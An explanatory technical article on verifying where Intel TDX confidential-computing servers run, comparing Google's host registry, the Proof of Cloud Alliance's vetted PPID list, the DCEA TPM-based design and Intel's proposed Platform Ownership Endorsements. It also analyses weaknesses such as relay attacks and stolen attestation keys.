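The hospital learns the most from the record's existence. If there is no record, it should assume the server isn't Google's, even if every signature is valid.

The firmware check in step 3 can't replace the lookup. Google lets anyone download the firmware, according to Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware*, so someone with their own TDX server could presumably run it and get the same MRTD.

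The gceprovenance command combines the lookup with a check of the quote. Google says it verifies the random bytes and the signatures up to Intel's root, but doesn't mention revocation lists or patch levels. So the hospital should still do step 2 separately, with the options for collateral and revocation turned on.

### Tying the quote to one virtual machine

Every trust domain on a server has that server's PPID. The hospital probably can't avoid sharing a server with other customers, because Google's *sole-tenant nodes*, which are servers reserved for one customer, don't support TDX, according to Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*. A record in the registry therefore can't show whether a quote came from the hospital's virtual machine or another customer's on the same server.

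Google's second check uses the quote's MROWNER field, which the host software sets when it creates the trust domain. On Google's servers that software belongs to Google, which fills the field with a hash of three facts about the virtual machine:

MROWNER = SHA384({"instanceId": …, "numericalProjectId": …, "zone": …})

The project number (123456789012 in the tutorial's example) identifies the customer's account for a group of cloud resources, and the instance ID (987654321098765) identifies one virtual machine. The zone in the example is us-central1-c. The hospital computes the same hash and compares all 48 bytes. It has to write the three values in the form Google uses, because even an extra space would change the whole hash.

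Each check fails to catch an impostor that the other would catch:

| What answers the hospital's request | Host lookup | MROWNER check |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's virtual machine at Google | Passes | Passes |
| A stranger's virtual machine at Google | Passes | Fails |
| A TDX server in the attacker's home | Fails | Can pass |
| A forgery made with a PCK stolen from another company's server | Fails | Can pass |
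| A forgery made with a PCK stolen from a Google host | Passes | Can pass |

MROWNER is readable in every quote, so the attacker at home, or anyone else who has seen an earlier quote from the hospital's machine, can pass the MROWNER check by copying the same 48 bytes into their own trust domain. They don't need to know the project number or instance ID. The field is reliable only when Google's software set it, and the host lookup is the hospital's evidence for that. Neither check stops someone who has extracted a key from one of Google's own hosts.

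Customers who rent a whole physical server may be another exception, because they normally supply the host software. The prototype in *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a paper on tying quotes to data centres, ran on "bare-metal" TDX machines of this kind at Google. If the registry includes such machines, their customers could choose any MROWNER and pass both checks. Google's tutorial doesn't discuss this case.

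To get real evidence, the hospital should also run the checks on its own computer and take the three values (the project number, zone and instance ID) from its own account records. Google's command gets them from the *metadata server*, a service that gives virtual machines at Google information about themselves. This works in the tutorial, where the virtual machine checks its own quote "for demonstration purposes", but an impostor could supply false metadata or simply print "OK".

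MROWNER doesn't directly identify the customer, because nobody can work backward from the hash to the project number. But someone who already knows the three values can confirm a match, and anyone can see that two quotes have the same MROWNER. MROWNER can therefore link quotes even when the PPID can't. Google doesn't support live migration for TDX, so a running virtual machine stays on one host, but it may start on a different one after a shutdown. The PPID would then change, while the project number, zone and instance ID could stay the same. The hospital should therefore repeat the host lookup after each restart.

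### What Google has to be trusted for

Intel's signature covers the PPID, so Google can't assign an invented PPID to a server. For the rest, the hospital relies on Google:

| Claim | Who makes it | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| The quote comes from the platform with this PPID | Intel | Intel's certificate and the signatures in the quote |
| The platform belongs to Google | Google | Google's control of the registry |
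| The platform is in us-central1 | Google | Google's control of the registry |
| The trust domain is the hospital's virtual machine | Google | The signatures in the quote, if Google's software set MROWNER |
| The firmware is Google's | Google | Google's signature |

The second and third claims have weaker protection than the last. Google Cloud publishes signed endorsements for its firmware, which a customer can check against a Google root certificate. The registry's example record has no signature, and the tutorial has no step for checking one. The hospital knows a record is authentic because it downloaded the record over an encrypted connection to Google.

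That is enough for a hospital deciding whether to send patient records today. It's less useful as evidence for someone else. The hospital could save Google's record and show it to an auditor a year later, but the auditor couldn't tell whether anyone had edited the file. Google could also change or delete a record without outsiders being able to detect it.

Looking up records one at a time also gives Google information that Intel doesn't get under DCAP. Each lookup sends the PPID to Google, which could record who asked about which host and when. The hospital could reveal less by saving the record and reusing it for a while.

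**Location.** Google describes the zone field as holding a "region/zone", but in the example it holds only the region, us-central1, which has several zones. The field doesn't give a building or an address. The MROWNER check is more precise because the hash includes the zone, us-central1-c. Google's command reports that it found the host's record, but its listed checks don't include comparing the record's location with the virtual machine's zone. A hospital that must keep its data in one country would need to read the location itself. It would still have to trust Google's record, because Intel's evidence wouldn't reveal that a server listed in Iowa was actually in Singapore.

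Google documents lookups by PPID but no way to download the full list of hosts. Guessing PPIDs won't work, because a 16-byte PPID has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Even if the registry held a million hosts, random guessing would take about 3 × 10³² tries on average to find one. An outsider can therefore confirm that a particular server is Google's but can't count Google's servers, except by collecting quotes from them.

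**Retired hosts.** Google's tutorial doesn't explain what happens to a record when a server leaves the data centre. If Google sold a server without resetting its keys and left the record in place, the buyer would own a machine that still appeared to be Google's. The buyer would also control the host software and could copy any customer's MROWNER.

A verifier could guard against this by rejecting old timestamps, but the timestamp shows when Google last provisioned the certificates, not when it last had the server. With a limit of one year, the host in the example would pass until February 17, 2027, even if Google had sold it the day after the record's date. A much shorter limit might reject hosts that Google still has, since Google doesn't publish how often it renews the certificates. It would be safer for Google to reset each server before disposing of it, because the server's new PPID wouldn't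 be in the registry.

### Which machines the registry could include

Google's tutorial uses a C3 machine and doesn't list the other machine types in the registry. The registry can include at most the types on which Google offers TDX. The table combines Google Cloud's list of zones with the dates in its release notes, as of August 2026.

| Machine type | Processor | Availability with TDX | Zones |
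|---|---|---|---|
| c3-standard | Sapphire Rapids | General, since September 27, 2024 | 21 |
| c3-standard with local SSD | Sapphire Rapids | Preview, since June 26, 2026 | 8 |
| c4-standard | Granite Rapids | Preview, since July 31, 2026 | 14 |
| a3-highgpu-1g, with one Nvidia H100 | Sapphire Rapids | General, since July 31, 2025 | 3 |

Google's other confidential machines, including the G4 type, use AMD processors, which have no PCK certificate and so no PPID. The G4 also has an Nvidia graphics processor and is available in far more zones than the A3.

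The registry is a poor guide to where Google does large-scale AI work. The A3 is the only machine type in the table with an accelerator. Google doesn't let customers join confidential machines with Nvidia accelerators into clusters, or attach its own AI chips (TPUs) to any confidential machine. The example record also has no field for accelerators, so a lookup wouldn't distinguish an A3 host from a C3 host in the same region.

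It's also unclear how firmly Google has committed to the registry. The release notes up to August 7, 2026 don't announce it. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, the main guide to the subject, mentions neither the registry nor MROWNER. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* explains MRTD and the four RTMRs but omits MROWNER. A company that builds its security on these checks is relying on a tutorial, and it has to run the checks itself or find another verifier, because Google's hosted attestation service accepts only machines that use AMD SEV.

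### Who uses it

Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain and helped create BuilderNet, has added the registry lookup, a single web request, to its library for verifying quotes. A user of a Flashbots service can now find out whether the service runs in a Google data centre or, as Flashbots puts it, "potentially someone's basement". This matters to Flashbots because its users have to trust whoever hosts the machine.

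The registry lookup adds little work for a busy service, because the PPID stays the same while the machine runs and a verifier doesn't need to repeat the lookup for each quote. Flashbots' *Attested TLS Protocol Redesign for Scale and Performance* reports that producing a TDX quote on Google's cloud takes about 39 milliseconds and that a machine can't produce several at once, which limits a virtual machine to about 25 quotes a second.

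Flashbots had considered a similar arrangement before it adopted Google's. Its research note *Cloud Runtime Assurance & TEE Attestations* (2025) describes a scheme in which the cloud company would track its active virtual machines and supply a list as part of attestation, using PPIDs. According to the note, customers would have to trust the company to supply a correct list. Google's registry requires the same trust, although it lists hosts rather than virtual machines.

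In 2026, Apple began running some of its AI features on Google servers that use Nvidia graphics processors and Intel processors with TDX. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, which Apple maintains to reduce the risk of tampering in the supply chain. The ledger is append-only, so Apple can add entries but can't quietly alter or remove old ones. For components that an attacker could use to steal user data, Apple also requires evidence from at least two independent vendors. Apple doesn't mention Google's registry, and its ledger covers only the machines that Apple uses, but the ledger would give an auditor the lasting evidence that an unsigned record can't.

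### Azure and other clouds

Microsoft's Azure also offers TDX, but customers get the quote less directly. According to the documentation for *tdx* (2025), an open-source package for checking Azure machines, the virtual machine first gets a report through its virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in many computers. It then sends the report to Azure's metadata service, which returns a TDX quote. The data in the quote help the customer verify the virtual TPM's key.

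The package checks these quotes with the same Google library as the tutorial. That library expects a PCK certificate chain inside the quote, so an Azure customer can apparently read the host's PPID too. But the package's procedure doesn't check whether the PPID belongs to Microsoft, so the PPID alone wouldn't distinguish an Azure host from a TDX server elsewhere.

MROWNER has no common meaning across clouds either. According to Phala's *attestation fields*, it is usually all zeros in deployments of dstack, the trust-domain toolkit that Chuang and colleagues attacked. A verifier written for Google's convention would reject those quotes, even if they came from honest servers. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves use Amazon's own attestation system instead of Intel's, so their evidence has no PPID.

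A hospital that uses several clouds would therefore need different software for each, and some clouds might have no public record of their hosts. Flashbots adopted Google's registry because it was already available, but would prefer Intel's signed ownership statements, which any hosting company could use.

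## Tying a quote to a known data centre

Google's registry doesn't help the hospital if the server it uses belongs to another company. Suppose the hospital buys a service from a small AI company, which says it rents TDX servers from a reputable hosting company. The hospital has no contract with the hosting company, and a quote doesn't show where a machine is. A server in the AI company's basement would produce an equally valid quote, and the AI company could open that server and steal its keys.

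*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) uses the term *proof of cloud* for cryptographic proof that a protected workload runs on hardware within a known provider's infrastructure. TDX customers already depend on whoever guards the data centre, and proof of cloud identifies that party. Google's registry is a simple form of proof of cloud.

Timing a machine's replies gives a rough estimate of how far away it is, and Flashbots considered location estimates of this kind in 2025. *Proof of Cloud*, the paper that tested its prototype on Google's bare-metal servers, reports that network noise makes such estimates inaccurate and that GPS or mobile-phone signals require extra hardware. Even an estimate accurate to a few kilometres couldn't distinguish a data centre from a nearby house.

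### Relay attacks

In a *relay attack*, someone passes off evidence from one machine as evidence about another. Suppose the AI company has server A in its basement and rents server B in a data centre.

The company could run the hospital's workload on A and answer the hospital's requests with quotes from B. This fails if the hospital checks that the quote's 64 free bytes contain the connection key's hash.

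The company has a better chance of deceiving the hospital if the hospital asks for a quote and a separate statement about the location. The company can then send A's quote with B's statement. Both are genuine, so the hospital will accept them unless something ties them together. *Proof of Cloud* calls this a "mix-and-match" attack. The TEE.fail researchers did something similar when they presented another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own.

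A list of PPIDs avoids this problem because the PPID is in the quote's own certificate chain. If B is on the list and A isn't, A's quote fails the lookup.

### The Proof of Cloud Alliance

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of companies mostly from the blockchain industry, maintains such a list for servers at several hosting companies. It shares its name with the paper and the general idea. *Proof of Cloud Website*, the source code for the alliance's site, describes a "vendor-neutral alliance" with a signed registry of hardware identities. It lists two members, the blockchain network Secret Network and the confidential cloud company Phala, and invites others to apply through an online form.

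That list of members is out of date, because zkVerify (2025), a company that checks cryptographic proofs for blockchains, announced in December 2025 that it had joined. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that Secret, NEAR, Oasis and Nillion announced a joint effort when they responded to TEE.fail.

The alliance plans three levels of verification, which the same assessment describes as they stood in the first half of 2026:

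| Level | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People confirm that a particular machine is under a particular provider's control | In use |
| 2 | A security chip in the server links the quote to the provider | Specified but not deployed |
| 3 | Continuous monitoring | Specified but not deployed |

### How a server joins the list

According to zkVerify, members check machines through audits, facility visits and direct attestations, and several members sign each entry. No member can approve or change an entry alone.

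The alliance held its first official ceremony at Devconnect, a conference for Ethereum developers. Phala's co-founders, Secret Network's chief executive and zkVerify took part. They attested five machines at two hosting companies, OVH and Leaseweb, and planned to add a sixth within weeks. zkVerify lists these steps:

- The participants used scripts prepared in advance, to avoid mistakes.
- They sent random challenges to the machines.
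- They verified the TDX quotes as they arrived.
- They hashed the results and compared the hashes with one another.
- They exchanged files securely for a later audit.

These steps give good evidence that five genuine TDX machines answered that day, and they make it hard for one participant to record a false PPID. They give much weaker evidence of which buildings the machines were in, because the participants could have done all of this over the internet, and a random challenge shows only that a machine is answering now. To establish location, the ceremony depends on the audits and visits, about which zkVerify gives no details. zkVerify also doesn't mention anyone opening a server to look for a device attached to its memory.

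### What the alliance's server does

A customer doesn't have to search the list. The Proof of Cloud Alliance's *Confidential VM Quote Processing Server* is open-source software that handles a quote as follows:

1. It verifies the quote with Intel's library.
2. It reads the PPID from the PCK certificate. For AMD machines, it reads AMD's chip ID instead.
3. It looks for that identifier on a list of revoked machines and a list of approved ones. If a machine is on both, the revocation takes precedence.
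4. If the machine passes, it issues a signed token.

The token contains a hash of the quote, the machine's identifier, a label, the time and the main measurements. The AI company could pass it to the hospital, which could check the signature without consulting the list. If the machine is unknown, the server refuses with "Machine is not whitelisted". If the alliance has revoked it, the refusal includes the date. The server can also report whether a machine is on the list without issuing a token.

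The alliance warns that a token isn't a decision to trust the workload. The hospital itself still has to check the measurements and the nonce.

The number of signers depends on how the operator sets up the software. In the standard mode, one server signs the token by itself. Someone who broke into a member's server could then steal the key and issue tokens for any machine, even if several members had signed the underlying list. An optional multi-signature mode combines partial signatures, so that no single signer is enough.

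Removal can also take effect late, because the alliance builds the revocation list into the software image and operators get new revocations only when they install a new image. A server running last month's image would still approve a machine that the alliance revoked last week. The token's documented contents include the time of issue but no expiry date, so the hospital should set its own age limit and reject older tokens.

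### Does a listed PPID prove enough?

Some users have complained that they can't tell how a machine got onto the list. They see a yes or no, but not who inspected the server, when, or what the inspectors looked for. They also object that nobody has shown them how to rule out tampering at the factory or during maintenance.

The available tools support the complaint about secrecy. In another repository, the Proof of Cloud Alliance documents a lookup that returns only whether a hardware ID is verified. zkVerify says the alliance posts all hardware evidence to a registry that anyone can inspect. But *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that the public log promised in the alliance's charter still had no search interface. The confidential-computing company iExec, in an article also called *Proof of Cloud*, writes that the alliance is building browser extensions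 that will show a blue check mark. That would be convenient, but users would learn even less about the inspection from it.

Users have also raised the concern that some members have a conflict of interest because they sell services that run on the servers they vouch for. Secret Network says it operates all of its SecretVM and SecretAI servers itself, at certified cloud providers. Having several members sign each entry reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if they all benefit from a longer list.

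The alliance doesn't seem to have answered these complaints directly, so its members' public statements are the closest thing to a reply. Phala (2025) says its servers are in professionally managed data centres with biometric access, video surveillance and tamper-evident hardware. It also says proof of cloud lets anyone "detect and revoke compromised or relocated hardware immediately".

The alliance's software can revoke a server, but someone has to notice the problem first. If a technician moved a listed server to a garage, or somebody attached a probe to its memory the day after the inspection, its PPID would stay the same and the lookup would still succeed. Level 3 monitoring might detect some of this, but it isn't in use.

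A listing is still useful because a dishonest operator would have to tamper with one of a small number of known machines, most of them in guarded buildings. For the hospital, a listing means that several companies say this machine was at OVH when they checked.

### A second chip as a witness

*Proof of Cloud* describes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), a design by researchers at Flashbots and the Technical University of Munich. DCEA replaces a visit with evidence from a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a separate security chip on the server's circuit board.

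A TPM records the software that a computer starts. Its Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs) work like the RTMRs in TDX. The TPM can sign its PCR values, and the result is also called a quote, referred to here as a *TPM quote* to distinguish it from SGX and TDX quotes.

Each TPM has a unique *endorsement key* and a certificate for that key. The TPM signs its quotes with another key, which customers can trace back to the endorsement key. An ordinary manufacturer's certificate shows only that the TPM is genuine, so DCEA needs the cloud company to issue the certificate and vouch that the chip is in its data centre.

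The hospital then has two signed statements, one from Intel vouching for the processor and one from the cloud company vouching for the TPM. The difficulty is showing that both chips are in the same server. Without that proof, the AI company could combine the processor in its basement with a TPM in the data centre.

### Where the measurements overlap

While the hospital's virtual machine starts, both TDX and the machine's virtual TPM record the software that loads. DCEA compares the two records:

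| Software | Virtual TPM | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | PCR 0 | MRTD |
| Firmware settings | PCRs 1 and 7 | RTMR[0] |
| Operating system kernel and boot parameters | PCRs 2 to 5 | RTMR[1] |
| Applications | PCRs 8 to 15 | RTMR[2] |

Software in the trust domain reads the TPM's event log, which lists the individual measurements, and uses it to work out the matching values for each row. The hospital can't just check whether the values in a row are equal, because RTMR[0], for example, combines measurements that the TPM divides between two registers, and every final value depends on the order of the entries.

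If the basement server starts different software from the rented one, the two records won't agree. But two servers that start the same software will produce the same measurements. The paper therefore calls the comparison a consistency check on the software, not a way to identify a machine. DCEA needs the keys to identify the machine.

### Managed clouds and rented servers

The paper describes two situations, which differ in who runs the software underneath the trust domain.

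In a *managed cloud*, the hospital or its supplier rents one virtual machine, and the cloud company runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM. The trust domain requests one quote from TDX and another from the virtual TPM, then compares them. The cloud company could make its virtual TPM sign anything, so the evidence depends on the company's honesty. The paper accepts this as "weaker but still economically rational", because a large cloud company would lose more from a scandal than it could gain by cheating. It also advises customers not to store secrets in the virtual TPM, since the host can read them.

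On a *bare-metal* server, the AI company rents the whole machine and installs its own hypervisor, while the cloud company still owns the server and guards the building. The hospital also has to worry about the AI company's hypervisor, which could be modified to spy on the trust domain through side channels or fake the virtual TPM. DCEA addresses this with the physical TPM and Intel's Trusted Execution Technology (TXT), a processor feature that measures the host's software as it starts.

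On such a server, DCEA works in four steps:

1. **Measure the host.** Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, the researchers' longer account of the work, explains that TXT resets the physical TPM and records the early boot software in PCR 17. Measurements of the host operating system and the virtual TPM program go into PCR 18.
2. **Lock the signing key.** The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while PCRs 17 and 18 contain approved values. If the AI company installs a modified hypervisor, those values change and the key becomes unusable. The physical TPM also signs a hash of the virtual TPM's public key, which connects the key to a chip that the cloud company has certified.
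3. **Tie the trust domain to the key.** The trust domain puts the hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its TDX quote.
4. **Check everything together.** The hospital sends a new nonce and gets both quotes. It verifies the signatures up to Intel and the cloud company, checks that the key hash in the TDX quote belongs to the key that signed the TPM quote, and compares the measurements.

Someone has to decide in advance which host software to approve. For an outsider to judge that software, the hypervisor and firmware should be open source, and the customer needs to be able to reproduce the measurements from the published code.

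### Attacks that DCEA should stop

*Proof of Cloud* considers six things that an attacker in control of the host software might try:

| Attack | Defence |
|---|---|
| Relay a TPM quote from another server | The key hash in the TDX quote and the nonce |
| Forge a TPM quote | The locked signing key |
| Present measurements from two different systems | The comparison of PCRs and RTMRs |
| Change messages on their way to or from the TPM | The signatures |
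| Substitute another TPM's certificate or key | The certificate chain and the key hash |
| Run a modified virtual TPM | PCRs 17 and 18, which no longer match the approved values |

All six apply to bare-metal servers. The paper counts only forgery and mismatched measurements as relevant in a managed cloud, because the cloud company runs the host.

The DCEA paper also proves that its design is equivalent to an ideal protected environment that can truthfully report its location, even if the attacker controls the host software. The proof assumes that the chips work as specified and that nobody tampers with them physically.

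One kind of relay still looks possible. Suppose the AI company installs the same approved software on basement server A and rented server B. When the trust domain on A asks for the virtual TPM's public key, the company's host software on A gives it B's key. A's quote then contains the hash of B's key, and the measurements match because both servers run the same software. If the company can also get B to sign the hospital's nonce, the four steps seem to succeed.

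In the published proof outline, a relay fails because the simulation detects a mismatch or the key won't unlock, but neither has to happen in this case. The attack would still fail if B's approved software refused to sign a nonce for an outsider, so the outcome depends heavily on the details of that software.

Flashbots suggests limiting how long the answers may take, since a relay adds delay. That would catch a relay to another continent but would probably miss one across a city, because a TPM takes about half a second to produce a quote, and that time varies by more than such a short relay would add.

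If the cloud company published which PPID belongs with which TPM, the hospital could check the PPID in the TDX quote against the TPM certificate and reject a pairing of A's PPID with B's certificate. Without such a record, the hospital can identify both chips but must rely on the AI company's host software to show that they belong together.

### Privacy and stolen keys

A virtual TPM's certificate can contain more information than the hospital needs. On Google's cloud, according to Flashbots, it includes the virtual machine's instance ID and project, which the AI company may not want to show its customers.

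*Proof of Cloud* therefore proposes making the comparison inside the trust domain, which would give the hospital only a yes or no. This works if the trust domain is real. But a thief with a stolen PCK can forge a quote for a trust domain that doesn't exist and answer "yes" on its behalf, and the hospital would never see the TPM evidence that might have exposed the forgery. This is an awkward weakness in the private version, because *Proof of Cloud* cites key theft as a reason why location matters.

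The paper also mentions a *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves a statement without revealing the information behind it. The AI company could prove that its two quotes match and that the TPM certificate comes from one of several approved cloud companies, without revealing which one. The proof would depend on the cloud company's signature as well as on what the trust domain reports. The researchers haven't built this, and they expect the main obstacle to be persuading cloud companies to publish the necessary data.

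### The prototype and its costs

The researchers measured the parts of their prototype separately, repeating each operation 500 times. The average times were roughly these:

| Operation | Google virtual machine | Bare-metal server |
|---|---|---|
| TPM quote | 0.3 seconds | 0.55 seconds |
| TDX quote | 0.05 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Comparison | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Sum | 0.55 seconds | 1.85 seconds |

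The paper's total of roughly 0.6 seconds fits only the virtual machine. The bare-metal figure for the TDX quote comes from a local server, and the researchers attribute the slowness to that server's configuration. The comparison time is an estimate based on a similar task, checking a TPM's event log against the TPM's own registers.

Even a two-second delay would hardly matter to a hospital that checks its server once at the start of a connection. A service with thousands of new connections a minute couldn't request a TPM quote for each one, but it could reuse a recent quote if its customers didn't insist on a new nonce.

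Availability is a bigger obstacle than speed. The paper compares what five cloud companies offer for TDX:

| Company | TDX virtual machines | Virtual TPM | Bare-metal TDX | Physical TPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Azure | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| IBM Cloud | Yes | Special offers | No | No |
| OVH | Yes | No | Yes | Special offers |
| Amazon | No | Yes | No | No |

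DCEA is harder to apply on Azure than the table suggests. Microsoft adds a layer of its own software, called a *paravisor*, between the hypervisor and the customer's operating system. The TDX measurements then cover the paravisor while the virtual TPM covers the customer's system, so the two records don't overlap in the way DCEA requires.

Azure customers can still use Microsoft's signature alone. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Secret Network lets servers on Azure join without manual approval because Microsoft signs the certificate for the virtual TPM's key, while servers elsewhere must be on a list or approved by a vote.

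DCEA also doesn't work on AMD's current processors, which measure a virtual machine at launch but have no equivalent of RTMRs. Arm has designed suitable registers, but the researchers knew of no commercial hardware that includes them. Cloud companies may not want to offer TPM access, since it means more work and could expose details of their internal systems.

### Servers that leave the building

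Neither the alliance's list nor DCEA detects when someone carries a server out of the data centre. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach call proof of cloud a "point-in-time snapshot" because it relies on the provider's inventory being correct. A dishonest data centre operator could give a vetted machine to an accomplice, who could attack it in private while it continued to pass the checks.

DCEA's design assumes that the cloud company erases the sensitive keys before a server leaves the data centre. If a thief takes the server with its TPM still on the board, the processor and TPM will keep producing matching evidence until the cloud company revokes the TPM's certificate. The alliance would likewise have to revoke the PPID. The speed of both revocations depends on how often someone checks that all the servers are still there.

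### Choosing between them

| | Alliance's list | DCEA in a managed cloud | DCEA on bare metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the location | Alliance members | The cloud company | The cloud company |
| What else the customer has to trust | The data centre's physical security | The cloud company's host software and physical security | The approved host software and the data centre's physical security |
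| Hardware | An SGX, TDX or AMD SEV-SNP server | A TDX virtual machine with a virtual TPM | A TDX server with TXT and a TPM that the cloud company has certified |
| Who can use it | Operators whose servers the members agree to vet | Customers of a cloud that offers the right measurements | Customers who can rent a whole server of this kind |
| Detects a modified hypervisor | No | No | Yes, if the change was there at launch |
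| Status | In use for a small number of servers | Prototype | Prototype |

The hospital can use the list today, and the hosting company only has to let the inspectors visit. This makes the list the more practical choice for servers at smaller companies. But members have to vet every processor individually, which may be feasible for a few dozen machines but not for a cloud company with a million.

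DCEA could cover a large fleet automatically once the cloud company had certified its TPMs. On bare metal, it is the only one of these methods that checks the hypervisor. It would be strongest combined with a record of PPIDs, which would expose both the relay between identical servers and a quote forged with a key from an unlisted machine. The cloud company is best placed to keep that record because it already knows which servers it owns.

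## Intel's signed statements of who owns a server

Google's registry and the alliance's list each cover only their own machines, but Intel has proposed a format that any hosting company could use. A *Platform Ownership Endorsement* (POE) is a signed statement that the platform with a given PIID belongs to a named owner. The hospital can check the statement on its own computer without consulting the owner's records.

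Intel explained the idea in a white paper, *Platform Ownership Endorsements for Confidential Computing*, which it last updated on December 12, 2025, according to Flashbots. The proposal by Bronk and colleagues defines the exact format. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Revision 01, from July 23, 2026, appears to be the latest. It expires on January 24, 2027, and can be changed or replaced before then. The proposal builds on another unfinished draft, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), a general format for the data that verifiers compare with attestation evidence.

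### How an operator makes a statement

Suppose the hospital's AI supplier rents servers from a hosting company that uses the domain name csp.example, the placeholder in Intel's draft. Flashbots' account of the white paper suggests that the hosting company would work like this:

1. It records the PRID of every processor it buys in a supply chain inventory.
2. It installs two processors in a server, which creates a PIID when it first starts.
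3. It obtains a *Platform Composition Manifest*, in which Intel certifies that the platform with this PIID consists of processors with these PRIDs.
4. It checks that both PRIDs are in its inventory.
5. It signs a POE for the PIID, or has someone else sign one.

The composition manifest is separate from the platform manifest, which the server produces for registration. The hosting company needs the composition manifest because a fraudster could copy a PIID from any quote and ask an issuer to endorse it. PRIDs can't be copied this way because they don't appear in quotes. An issuer that compares the composition manifest with purchase records therefore has much better evidence than one that accepts a PIID from an email.

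After a reset, a new composition manifest would contain the same two PRIDs, so the hosting company could recognise the machine and sign a new statement.

It isn't clear how an operator gets a composition manifest. Intel's documentation for direct registration describes a reply that contains only the PPID. The draft doesn't mention composition manifests, and a POE has no field for PRIDs. The hospital can't tell from a POE whether the issuer checked an inventory or just copied the number from a quote.

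Repairs create a smaller problem, because a server can keep its PIID, and therefore its POE, after both original processors have been replaced. That's reasonable if the hosting company installed the replacements itself, but the company's composition manifest would be out of date.

### The example in the draft

Bronk and colleagues include a complete sample statement. Without the technical labels, it contains:

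| Part | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signer's name | csp.example | Tells a reader who issued the statement |
| Signature method | ECDSA with SHA-384 | Tells the verifier how to check the signature |
| Refresh address | A web address containing the PIID | Shows where to get a newer statement |
| Certificate chain | Two certificates | Connects the signing key to an authority |
| Statement ID | 16 bytes | Changes whenever the issuer signs a new version |
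| Binding ID | 16 bytes | Stays the same while the PIID and owner stay the same |
| PIID | 16 or 32 bytes | Identifies the platform |
| Owner's name | csp.example | Identifies the owner |
| Start | June 2, 2026 | Begins the period in which the statement applies |
| End | June 2, 2031 | Ends that period |

The central part of a statement is a rule that if the PIID in the server's evidence equals a given value, the owner is csp.example. Each statement contains exactly one such rule, so a company with 1,000 servers has to sign 1,000 statements. The company can therefore give each server its own dates and replace one statement without changing the others.

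The two IDs are for bookkeeping, and verifiers aren't allowed to base a decision on either one. The recommended binding ID is the first 16 bytes of a hash of the part of the statement containing the PIID and owner, with a few bits set to mark the format. An ID made this way stays the same if the hosting company renews the statement without changing the owner, so it shows that both versions describe the same relationship.

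The owner's name can be up to 1,024 bytes of text. Bronk and colleagues prefer a domain name that the owner controls, because domain names are unique and people can read them. They also allow other globally unique forms, such as a Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies companies in financial transactions. The code may be more useful to an investigator, because a domain name doesn't show which company in a corporate group runs the server.

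The draft defines "owner" as the operational entity that controls the platform. If a bank buys servers and leases them to the hosting company, the POE should presumably name the hosting company, even though the bank has legal title.

The format permits only one fact about the owner, its name, and has no field for a country, a building or the accelerators in the server. Flashbots describes a matching POE as proof that the workload runs on hardware the cloud company endorsed as being in one of its data centres, but the company would have to promise that location elsewhere, for example in a published policy. Bronk and colleagues allow issuers to sign other kinds of claims later, so a future version could include a location.

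### Matching a statement with a quote

The AI company sends the hospital a TDX quote from its rented server, along with the hosting company's POE. The hospital first checks the quote in the usual way, including the PCK certificate chain. It then checks the POE:

1. It follows the POE's certificate chain to a root certificate that it already trusts, and checks that nobody has revoked the certificates.
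2. It verifies the signature on the statement.
3. It confirms that the statement uses a version of the format that it supports and contains exactly one platform and one owner.
4. It checks the dates.
5. It compares the PIID in the statement with the PIID in the PCK certificate, byte for byte.
6. If they match, it adds "the owner is csp.example" to what it knows about the server.

The dates in step 4 include those of the certificates. If the statement runs from s to e, and certificate i in the chain runs from bᵢ to fᵢ, the statement counts at time t only if

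max(s, b₁, …, bₙ) ≤ t ≤ min(e, f₁, …, fₙ).

For example, the sample statement runs until June 2031, but if the signing certificate expired on January 1, 2028, the hospital would have to reject the statement after that day. The hosting company could fix this by getting a new certificate for the same signing key. It wouldn't have to sign the statement again, because the signature doesn't cover the certificate chain.

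If step 5 fails, the quote is still valid, but the hospital has no evidence of who owns the server. A program that accepts any valid quote would continue anyway, so the hospital needs its own rule that requires an owner's name and lists the acceptable ones. Bronk and colleagues insist on keeping this rule separate from the verifier, which must report the name exactly as written and whose result must not depend on the name.

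Like a list of PPIDs, this check stops the AI company from pairing a basement server's quote with a rented server's paperwork. But a POE contains no evidence about the hypervisor, so Flashbots still sees a use for DCEA.

A POE is also better evidence for an auditor than Google's unsigned record. The hospital can save the quote, the POE and the certificates, and the auditor can verify all the signatures years later. Whoever runs the verifier chooses the date to check against, so an auditor in 2029 could test whether the POE applied on a day in 2027. The hospital should also save that day's revocation lists.

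### Who signs, and who decides whom to believe

Intel certifies the PIID in the PCK certificate and, under the white paper's scheme, the list of processors in the composition manifest. It doesn't sign POEs, and it has little basis for doing so, since it registers servers without checking who bought them. The draft uses separate root certificates, policies and ways of withdrawing a statement for Intel's certifications and for POEs.

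The party that signs the statement is the *issuer*, which can be the owner or someone else. A small hosting company without its own certificate authority might pay a provisioning service to sign for it. A public authority could also be an issuer. The format is the same whoever signs, and the draft sets no conditions for becoming an issuer.

Suppose the AI company creates a root certificate on a laptop and signs a POE declaring that csp.example owns the server in the company's basement. It can also name csp.example as the signer. The signature is correct, the dates are current and the PIID matches the quote. The hospital rejects the statement only because it doesn't trust the laptop's root certificate.

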